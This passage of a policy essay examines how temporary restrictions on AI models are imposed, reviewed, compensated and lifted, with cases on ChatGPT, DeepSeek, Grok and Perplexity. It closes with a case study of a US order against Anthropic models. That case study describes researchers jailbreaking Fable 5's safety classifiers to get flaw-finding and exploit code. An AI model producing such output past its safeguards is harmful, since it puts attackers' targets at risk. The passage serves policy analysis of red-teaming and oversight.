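| Italy, ChatGPT | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks | Changes to the service, partly visible to anyone |
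| South Korea, DeepSeek app | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | 10 weeks | An investigation, corrections and some promises |
| Malaysia, Grok | 11 to 23 January 2026 | 12 days | "Confirmation" of unspecified measures |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | 3 weeks | A written commitment |
| Philippines, Grok | 16 to 21 January 2026 | 5 days | A check by officials, with no published method |

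Italy's data protection authority set no end date for its order against ChatGPT. The Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) that the order would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy rules. The three-month cap did not apply because the authority used a different article of the data protection regulation, which allows temporary limits without setting a maximum length. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter.

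The two sides met by video on 5 April, and six days later the authority replaced its general demand with nine specific measures, listed in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. These included publishing a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, letting people object to that use, and asking users their age and shutting out those who said they were minors. For the other two, OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

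Blitz quotidiano reported that ChatGPT returned two days before the April deadline, after OpenAI sent the authority a note describing its changes. Visitors to the website could see the notice and the age question, but they couldn't check whether OpenAI honoured an objection to training, and a child could get past the age question by lying. None of the nine measures dealt with the 20 March leak of conversations and payment details, which the news agency AGI had reported alongside the order.

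The authority suspended its order rather than revoking it, and continued the investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI called disproportionate and said it would appeal. Allowing the service to return therefore had not settled whether OpenAI had broken the law.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, took longer but restricted less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, agreed to the Commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads of its chatbot app. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. After examining the app's data traffic and DeepSeek's practices, the Commission announced in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and had sent the text of their prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had by then stopped sending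 the prompts and revised its privacy policy. The Commission recommended that it also delete the prompts it had already sent, but relied on DeepSeek's word that it would. Downloads resumed four days after the announcement.

The Grok blocks followed similar complaints but were lifted on weaker evidence. Malaysia's communications regulator had asked X and xAI for stronger safeguards, but their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator then blocked Grok until effective safeguards were in place, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). It met the companies on 21 January and lifted the block within days. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the regulator cited confirmation of new measures but did not identify them.

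Indonesia was more open about relying on a promise. X had submitted a written commitment with concrete steps, which a senior official called "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry said the return was conditional and that checks would be continuous.

Only the Philippines reported that officials had checked the safeguards before lifting the block. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes an official of the Philippine cybercrime agency: "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied." Outsiders cannot tell how thorough that check was without the prompts, the number of attempts and the results.

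On 9 March, more than five weeks after the last of these blocks ended, Offlimits used Grok to make the video of a man undressing that later persuaded the Amsterdam court. Offlimits ran its tests in the Netherlands, and Grok's safeguards may have been different in Asia, but the video is still a good reason to doubt that the companies' confirmation was enough. Officials could have run a few hundred test prompts in each country at very little cost, and repeated them every week after access returned.

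### How research turned the neonicotinoid restriction into a ban

Research led the European Union to make its restriction of neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, permanent. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority reported that three of them posed risks to honeybees and that important data were missing. From December 2013 the Commission barred the use of those three on many crops that attract bees, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, with exceptions such as use in greenhouses.

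The regulation had no expiry date, although newspapers called it a two-year ban. The Commission had committed only to start reviewing new scientific information within two years, and the restriction lasted five years.

Research continued during the restriction, with mixed results. A Swedish team compared fields of oilseed rape grown from treated and untreated seed, which farmers had sown before the restriction began. Wild bees were scarcer and bumblebee colonies grew less near the treated fields, but the team found no significant effect on honeybees. A larger experiment, funded partly by the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta, covered 33 sites in three countries. It found harm to honeybees in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany. EFSA gathered more than 1,500 studies and concluded in February 2018 that most uses posed a risk to bees. Two months later the member states backed a ban on all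 outdoor use.

Bayer and Syngenta had meanwhile challenged the 2013 restriction. In May 2018 the EU's General Court upheld it, ruling that the Commission could act on solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about a pesticide's safety, even if the scientific question remained open. Bayer appealed and lost in 2021. But on the same day as its 2018 ruling, the court annulled most of a similar restriction on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. Fipronil's manufacturer, BASF, had waited almost five years for that decision.

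The review worked because one agency was responsible for collecting the evidence and scientists could still run field trials. The restricted insecticides were also the same chemicals in 2018 as in 2013, so a study that took four years was still relevant. But few people will still want a frontier model after five years, so restricting one for that long would amount to a permanent ban whatever the studies found.

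### Why temporary measures persist

Restrictions persist partly because officials fear blame and partly because the people who would oppose them stop trying. A developer may move its staff elsewhere, its former customers may get used to another product, and after a year hardly anyone is asking for the restricted product to return. Competitors that gained those customers still have a reason to defend the restriction.

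The Indonesian ministry that readmitted Grok after three weeks kept the American discussion site Reddit blocked for 11 years. It restored access in July 2026 after Reddit complied with the ministry's rules, according to Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026). A plausible explanation is that the companies differed in how much they wanted to return and how quickly they offered concessions. If so, the length of a block without an expiry date may depend more on the company's bargaining than on the harm.

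Officials can also add conditions while a company is negotiating to get back into a market. They can ask for changes that have little to do with the original emergency, and the company may agree because each extra week costs it more than the change. It is hard to see why Italy's media campaign about training data belonged in an urgent order, though it may have been a reasonable way to inform people. The Italian authority did at least let ChatGPT return before the campaign was due. An authority should list the conditions for lifting a restriction in its first order and add new ones only if it finds a new danger.

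Automatic expiry does not keep a restriction temporary if renewal becomes routine. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. Legislators who let a security power expire risk blame for the next attack, and officials who let an AI restriction expire would face a similar risk.

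The record for AI is more encouraging so far. All five blocks in the table ended within 10 weeks, and the US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models lasted 18 days. These services had millions of users who noticed when they were gone, and their developers could afford lawyers and rapid changes. A small company with an obscure medical model would have less influence, and a restriction on its model might last longer on the same evidence.

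A legislature could make a mistaken restriction less likely to persist by having a different body, such as a court or an independent panel, decide on the second renewal. That body would have less to lose by admitting that the first order was a mistake. The legislature could also cap the restriction's total length, for instance at 90 days for a model on the developer's servers, after which the authority must propose a permanent rule or lift the restriction. A cap will sometimes release a dangerous model because the tests were too hard to finish in time. The legislature could reduce that risk by allowing one longer extension if the independent body finds that a specific test is under way and will probably settle the question.

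### Restoring a restriction after new evidence

Officials will lift restrictions more readily if they can restore them quickly. Italy's suspension of its order is a useful model because the authority expressly kept the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI did not meet the conditions properly. Both sides therefore knew that the service's return was conditional.

Article 6 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation lists reasons for reopening closed proceedings against an AI developer, which an authority could adapt for restrictions. The Commission can reopen a case if the measures it requested prove ineffective, for example if a new jailbreak defeats a model's filter. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a developer's report that left out failed tests.

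An authority should need new evidence to restore a restriction. Otherwise, it could avoid the cap by letting each order expire and reissuing it the next day. The new evidence could be a test result, an incident or a change to the model, including an update that weakens a safeguard. The case is harder when the evidence comes from a test that the authority could have run during the first restriction but neglected. The danger may be real, so the authority should be able to act on the result, but the days already used should count towards the cap.

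The second restriction can usually be shorter and narrower because the testers already know the model, the replica networks exist, and the developer has set up access. In the bank example, repeating the full comparison would take 17 days without the setup time and the margin, while checking a single new jailbreak might take two days. The authority could restrict only the function that the jailbreak exposes, so that people who use the model for other things can continue.

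Frequent interruptions also cause problems. A hospital cannot build a service on a model that may become unavailable every few months, so it may choose a worse but more dependable one. The authority can reduce this problem by publishing in advance which test results would lead it to reimpose a restriction, and by letting critical users keep using the model under supervision.

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. Lifting a delay on publication is final, so the authority should require stronger evidence for that step than for letting the developer offer the same model on its own servers. It could allow the hosted service first, and publication only after several months of use and attempted attacks.

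## Protecting the restricted party through hearings, compensation and review

An end date limits how long a mistaken restriction lasts, but a developer also needs a way to challenge the order sooner, and perhaps to recover its losses. An authority can act more fairly on limited evidence if it gives notice, written reasons, a prompt hearing and access to the evidence, and if someone else can overturn its decision. Courts also require security to cover the restricted party's losses, which governments often don't have to give.

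### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* allows an American judge to issue a preliminary injunction only after the other side has had notice. A temporary restraining order can come first, but the restricted party can then, with two days' notice or less, ask the judge to end it. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* requires the judge to dissolve the order if the applicant does not pursue its request for an injunction at the hearing that follows.

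An AI authority could follow the same sequence. If a suspected model runs on the developer's servers and the danger is not immediate, giving two or three days' notice adds little risk. The developer may have an innocent explanation, for instance that the testers used an altered copy or that the attack code the model wrote doesn't run. If the developer is about to publish the weights, notice could prompt it to publish them within the hour, so the authority should impose the restriction first and hold the hearing within days.

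The written reasons should identify the model version, the dangerous task, and the number of attempts and successes, and explain why a lighter measure would not be enough. A developer told only that its model "raises security concerns" cannot fix the fault or dispute it.

Someone other than the official who restricted a model should hear the appeal, because that official has a career interest in having been right. In the United States, a developer restricted by an agency's own order would usually have to sue. To have the order lifted before trial, the developer must apply to the court and pass the four-part test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter*. The judge can also require the developer to post security, even though the government posted none. A legislature could make the agency the applicant instead, by requiring it to ask a judge to confirm its order within a week.

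### What Regulation 2026/1755 grants, and when

The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 contains several of these protections, but they apply late in the process. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents if they keep the contents secret.

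None of these rights begins before the preliminary findings, but the Commission can use its interim power under Article 5(3) only before it opens proceedings. A developer could therefore have to keep its model off the market while the regulation itself gives it no hearing, no access to the file and no compensation.

General EU law fills part of this gap. The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them, and a developer can ask the EU's courts to suspend or annul the order. But the regulation doesn't specify how much evidence the developer would see or how quickly. The Commission could settle this itself by attaching a summary of the evidence to every interim order and accepting a reply within five days.

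### How an American bond works

Under Rule 65(c), a court may grant an interim order only if the applicant gives security. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge sets an amount to cover the costs and damages of a party "found to have been wrongfully enjoined or restrained".
2. The applicant deposits the money or buys a bond from a surety, a company that promises to pay if the applicant has to.
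3. While the order is in force, the restricted party keeps a record of its losses.
4. If the order proves wrongful, the restricted party proves its losses in the same case, without a new lawsuit, and collects up to the amount of the security.

The First Circuit's *Global NAPs, Inc. v. Verizon New England, Inc.* (2007) shows how security can compensate a party restricted by a provisional order. Verizon was about to disconnect Global NAPs, another telecommunications company, over unpaid charges. Global NAPs told the courts that disconnection would be fatal to its business, and it obtained two orders that kept the service running while it disputed the debt. In return, it gave security of $1 million and then another $15 million. Global NAPs lost in April 2006, Verizon submitted evidence that its losses exceeded $16 million, and Verizon received the money five weeks later.

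Global NAPs had earlier offered to pay Verizon's whole claim of more than $56 million over time if it lost. After losing, it argued that it owed at most about $7.5 million. The appeals court was unsympathetic because the company had known what the injunction could cost it when it asked for one. A bond lets the applicant know in advance the most it can lose, provided it acts in good faith, and lets the restricted party collect even if the applicant has gone bankrupt.

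American authorities differ on when the restricted party can collect compensation. The US Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214. Injunctions* requires a final judgment first. But a federal appeals court held that a finding of wrongful restraint is enough for a temporary restraining order, according to Justia's *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014). The difference matters when an applicant drops its lawsuit after the order has caused harm.

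The amount is often disputed too. In Quimbee's *Save Our Sonoran, Inc. v. Flowers*, an environmental group stopped construction of a gated community in the desert and had to post a $50,000 bond. Both sides appealed, the group because it wanted a nominal sum and the builder because $50,000 would not cover its losses.

### The English promise, and why public bodies are often excused

An applicant for an interim injunction in England normally gives a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay for losses if the order turns out to be unjustified. English courts have required this since the first half of the nineteenth century, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013). The applicant may have to pay even if it was not at fault, although a judge can refuse compensation to a defendant who behaved badly.

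Public bodies are often exempt from both devices. Rule 65(c) exempts the US government and its agencies. English judges decide case by case, usually in the government's favour. In 1973 the British government capped the price of tranquillisers made by Hoffmann-La Roche. The House of Lords let the government enforce the cap while the company challenged it, without promising compensation, because the government had a duty to enforce what appeared to be valid law and any payment would have come from taxpayers. Lord Wilberforce dissented because the state's health service bought the drugs and would keep the savings even if the cap proved unlawful.

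In the Sinaloa case, the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of a company that it accused of promoting shares illegally. Barclays, which held six of the company's accounts, wanted the regulator to promise to cover any losses the order caused to outsiders. The UK Supreme Court held that a public authority doing its duty generally need not make such a promise. The regulator did have to pay outsiders' reasonable costs of complying with the order, such as searching for accounts.

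The case for compensation is strongest when the body that imposes a restriction also benefits from it. Lord Wilberforce's argument would apply to a government that barred the public from using an AI model while its own agencies kept using it.

Article 5.7 gives a restricted exporter no compensation. Only its government can bring a complaint to the WTO. If that government wins and the restriction continues, it may eventually be allowed to impose extra duties on the other state's goods, as the United States and Canada did over beef. The revenue goes to that government's treasury, not to the farmers who lost sales.

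### How liability changes the number of requests

Making applicants pay for mistaken restrictions discourages weak requests, but it can also discourage sound ones, because the applicant usually receives only part of the benefit. In the earlier bank example, a 30-day restriction prevents an expected $100 million of damage, against an expected loss of $47.5 million from restricting a harmless model. Suppose one small bank would suffer $10 million of the possible $2 billion in damage. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, the restriction is worth $500,000 to that bank. The bank would not risk an expected bill of $47.5 million to get it, even though the total expected benefit exceeds the expected loss.

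An agency that had to pay compensation from its own budget would also have a reason to avoid imposing restrictions, because the damage they prevent would have fallen on other people. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* gives the fear of deterring public bodies as a reason for excusing them from paying.

An agency that pays no compensation may restrict too much. If the probability of danger were only 1 per cent, the restriction would avert $20 million of expected damage at an expected cost of $49.5 million. An official who would be blamed for an attack, but whose agency would not bear that cost, might still impose it.

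### The injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how much can go wrong at the preliminary stage and how a fast appeal can limit the damage. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Amazon complained that Comet was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand on 31 October, and sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

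On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the customer data it had obtained that way. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity argued that it would lose its early lead in AI shopping and its multimillion-dollar investment in its Comet browser. Chesney replied that Comet could still use the rest of the web, and that losses from illegal conduct deserve little protection.

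Perplexity had asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market valuation. Chesney refused because the order threatened neither the whole company nor its whole investment in Comet, and because the evidence did not let her estimate the smaller loss. She was right that $1 billion was far too much, but she required no bond at all, when the lack of an estimate was a better reason to ask for more evidence. Since a bond normally caps what a restricted party can recover, Perplexity might have recovered nothing if the order had taken effect and later proved wrong.

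Chesney delayed the injunction for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the appeals court, but refused a longer delay. Perplexity appealed the next day (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*). The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on 16 March, one day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The court then kept the injunction on hold until it had decided the appeal (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

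The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, reports that one judge worried about "unintended consequences" because the hacking law is decades older than AI agents. On 4 August the court reversed, holding that the law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer and that this person was the user. It treated the assistant as only a tool and found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that a product built differently might get a different result.

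The court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon said the assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the court thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen to use. Chesney had found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity intended to continue. That intention shows the conduct would go on, but not that it would do damage money couldn't repair. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls her conclusions on these points "thin and largely circular".

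More testing would not have prevented this error, because the main disagreement was about a word in a statute. Chesney herself had thought it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A clear technical account helped the appeals court, which said that a brief from EFF, a digital rights group, "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". EFF supported Perplexity, so its account needed checking, but a body that reviews AI restrictions should accept such submissions.

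The reversal was also preliminary, and Amazon could still win. The court expressly declined to set general rules for AI agents, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service and try other claims. We can infer little from one reversal about how often preliminary rulings are wrong.

The pauses on the injunction protected Perplexity better than a bond could have. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, confirm that the injunction never took effect. Without the pauses, it would have shut Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts for 20 weeks, long enough for customers to settle on a rival. The full appeal was too slow to prevent that, but the court paused the order only six days after Perplexity appealed.

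A restriction protects nobody while it is paused. If Amazon was right, the unlawful access continued for those 20 weeks. That may be tolerable for online shopping, but an automatic pause would defeat the purpose of an order against a model that can break into banks. Such an order should take effect at once, with an appeal decided within days. For slower or repairable harms, a short delay like Chesney's is the better rule.

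### Free-speech limits on orders before publication

American developers could also challenge a restriction as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. No binding precedent settles whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a model's algorithms, its weights or the text that people produce with it. Mark and Scher (2025), who both work at AI safety organisations, predict in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably protect the algorithms and the text but not the weights.

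A ban on publishing particular information is almost always unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, which left little for the order to protect, and the government dropped the case.

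Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that happen to affect speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards such a scheme needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They expect limits on releasing models to fall into this category.

That may be too optimistic for a provisional restriction, because an urgent order against one named developer looks more like an injunction than a licensing scheme. The risk is greatest when an authority tries to stop researchers publishing a paper about a jailbreak, and lower when the order concerns what a model does, such as running attack software. The four safeguards are worth having in either case, and they largely overlap with the protections that fairness requires.

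### Secret evidence and political favouritism

A government may want to keep its evidence secret because publishing it would help criminals or expose an intelligence source. But an order that nobody can examine could rest on a faulty test or on an official's dislike of the company.

With AI, the authority can often show the developer evidence without exposing a secret source. Suppose a spy reports that criminals are using a model to attack banks. The authority can keep the report secret, run its own test of the model, and show the prompts and outputs to a few of the developer's engineers. Sharing these reveals little to the engineers, because they already have the model.

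If even that is too risky, the authority could give access only to outside lawyers and experts, as the Commission's regulation does for business secrets. Britain uses lawyers with security clearance in some national security cases, but once they have seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss it with their client. This would seriously handicap the developer in a dispute about AI, because its engineers are the people most likely to notice a badly designed test. The reviewing judge should therefore have an independent technical adviser, and the authority should not be able to renew an order that rests only on evidence the developer has never seen.

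Favouritism is hard to detect from one order, because a restriction on a government critic's model may look reasonable by itself. The reviewing body therefore needs to know how the authority treated similar models. The authority should file its comparison of the restricted model with its rivals alongside the order, and disclose any contact it had with competitors or political officials about the case.

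### Customers who are not parties

The bond under Rule 65(c) covers only the losses of a wrongly restricted party, so a hospital that loses access to a model because of an order against the model's developer would ordinarily have no claim on it. Under English rules, the judge should consider whether the applicant must also cover losses to outsiders, and private applicants for freezing orders usually have to. In one case, an order held cargo on a ship in the port of Barry, and the applicant had to promise to cover the port authority's lost income.

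Sometimes a promise of compensation isn't enough. In another shipping case, the Court of Appeal refused to continue an order on any terms because it could have trapped an innocent owner's ship indefinitely. A hospital that cannot safely replace a model within a week is in a similar position, and an exemption would help it more than compensation would.

Customers have to identify themselves before anyone can exempt them. Lord Mance, who wrote the Sinaloa judgment, thought that a blanket promise to cover third parties' losses would give them no incentive to come forward with real concerns, according to Solicitors Journal's *FSA did not need to cover third party losses from freezing injunction*. An AI authority could publish a contact point with each order and answer urgent exemption requests within a day.

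### Who should pay for a wrongful restriction

A restriction can be sensible when the authority imposes it and still turn out to be wrongful. In the bank example, 95 out of 100 such orders would restrict harmless models. Compensation would therefore mostly share the cost of caution rather than penalize bad decisions.

| Option | Who bears the loss | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
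| State compensation | Taxpayers | The public pays for its own protection | Developers may exaggerate their losses |
| Industry fund | All frontier developers, through a levy | Rivals return part of what they gained | Careful developers subsidise careless ones |
| Fast review without payment | The developer and its customers, for a shorter time | Shortens the loss for customers too | Hurried reviewers may release a dangerous model |
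| Neither payment nor fast review | The developer and its customers | Never deters a sound order | The authority has little reason to be careful |

Fast review is valuable even without compensation. Suppose an independent panel in the bank example examines each order on day 7 and lifts half of the wrongful ones. Each early release saves 23 days, or about $38 million. Averaged over all orders, including those against dangerous models, the saving is 0.95 × 0.5 × $38.3 million, or about $18 million per order. If the panel also releases one dangerous model in ten, the expected damage is 0.05 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $10 million per order. The panel is therefore worth having unless it releases more than about 18 per cent of the dangerous models. That threshold would be far lower if the possible harm were a pandemic.

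Review cannot restore what a developer loses in the first week of a restriction, and a small developer might not survive those losses. An industry fund could compensate developers whose restricted models prove harmless. This would also weaken rivals' incentive to send in alarming reports, because they would share the cost of compensation. But a flat levy would weigh most heavily on the smallest developers, so the charge should depend on revenue.

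State compensation is the better choice for most wrongful restrictions, as long as the money comes from general funds rather than the agency's budget. The agency should still have to publish each payment, so that legislators can see whether it restricts too often. The state should pay nothing to a developer that withheld evidence or obstructed the tests, in line with the English rule on defendants who behave badly.

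Legislators would also have to avoid a dispute like the one over Perplexity's $1 billion. They could require every frontier developer to file audited figures for each model's daily profit before any suspicion arises, and cap compensation at that daily amount. The same figures would go to tax inspectors and investors, which could discourage developers from inflating them to win larger payments.

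## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, step by step

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, a day after officials heard that researchers had got past the safeguards on one of them. It lifted the restriction 18 days later. The government has not published its evidence, but leaked letters, Anthropic's posts and testimony to Congress contain enough detail to judge most of the order's design.

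### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers that block dangerous security requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, trusted organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people.

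Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

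Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call on another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

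Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm, Washington time, to take down both models within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered citizens of allied countries, many foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about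 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### What each side said about the bypass

The government's account became public mainly through the presidential adviser David Sacks, who posted it on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a bypass of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition, and denied that the order was related to earlier disputes. White House officials also called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from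 Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the shutdown, gives a very different account. It says the government had offered only verbal evidence. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before release, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could stop every narrow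 jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not claim to have offered to repair the fault or pause Fable 5 that Friday, and according to its own sources, it argued that the bypass was unimportant. But no company can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by the afternoon the only real choice was to withdraw the models.

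The more important disagreement is about which abilities the bypass unlocked. If other models already offered all of them, the bypass added almost no harm, and a shutdown could not pass any break-even test. If they included the abilities that set Mythos apart, the administration had good reason to act quickly.

Officials may also have had other evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own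 analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The government has not published any such evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before the letter.

### What the later tests found

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and published its conclusions on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned the code in its first statement.

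Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, at least eight, could write the exploit code. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere getting Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Given Kimi K2.7's results, a Chinese user would have gained nothing from Fable 5 on these particular tasks.

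Anthropic ran this comparison itself, did not say how many attempts each model made, and had a large financial interest in the result. Anthropic does have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, but she got the report from Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter backing the company, though Dawn does not report whether they had seen the evidence.

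More seriously, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It shows that those flaws were easy to find, but not what the technique would do with flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test on harder targets, which would have addressed the government's main worry.

Anthropic explains the bypass by what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in this margin but not the dangerous ones, and Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. This explanation fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit code, because Anthropic's later post on its safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's best answer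 is that much weaker models could write the same code. That makes the output harmless in practice, but the filter still missed something it was supposed to catch.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to close the gap. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for these false alarms. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. A high success rate against one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier would block techniques nobody has reported yet.

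According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own account, though some later commentators repeat it as an independent finding. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

### How the controls ended

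Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible with current methods, so requiring it for release would have kept Fable 5 off the market indefinitely.

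On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials could release it first because they knew who would be using it.

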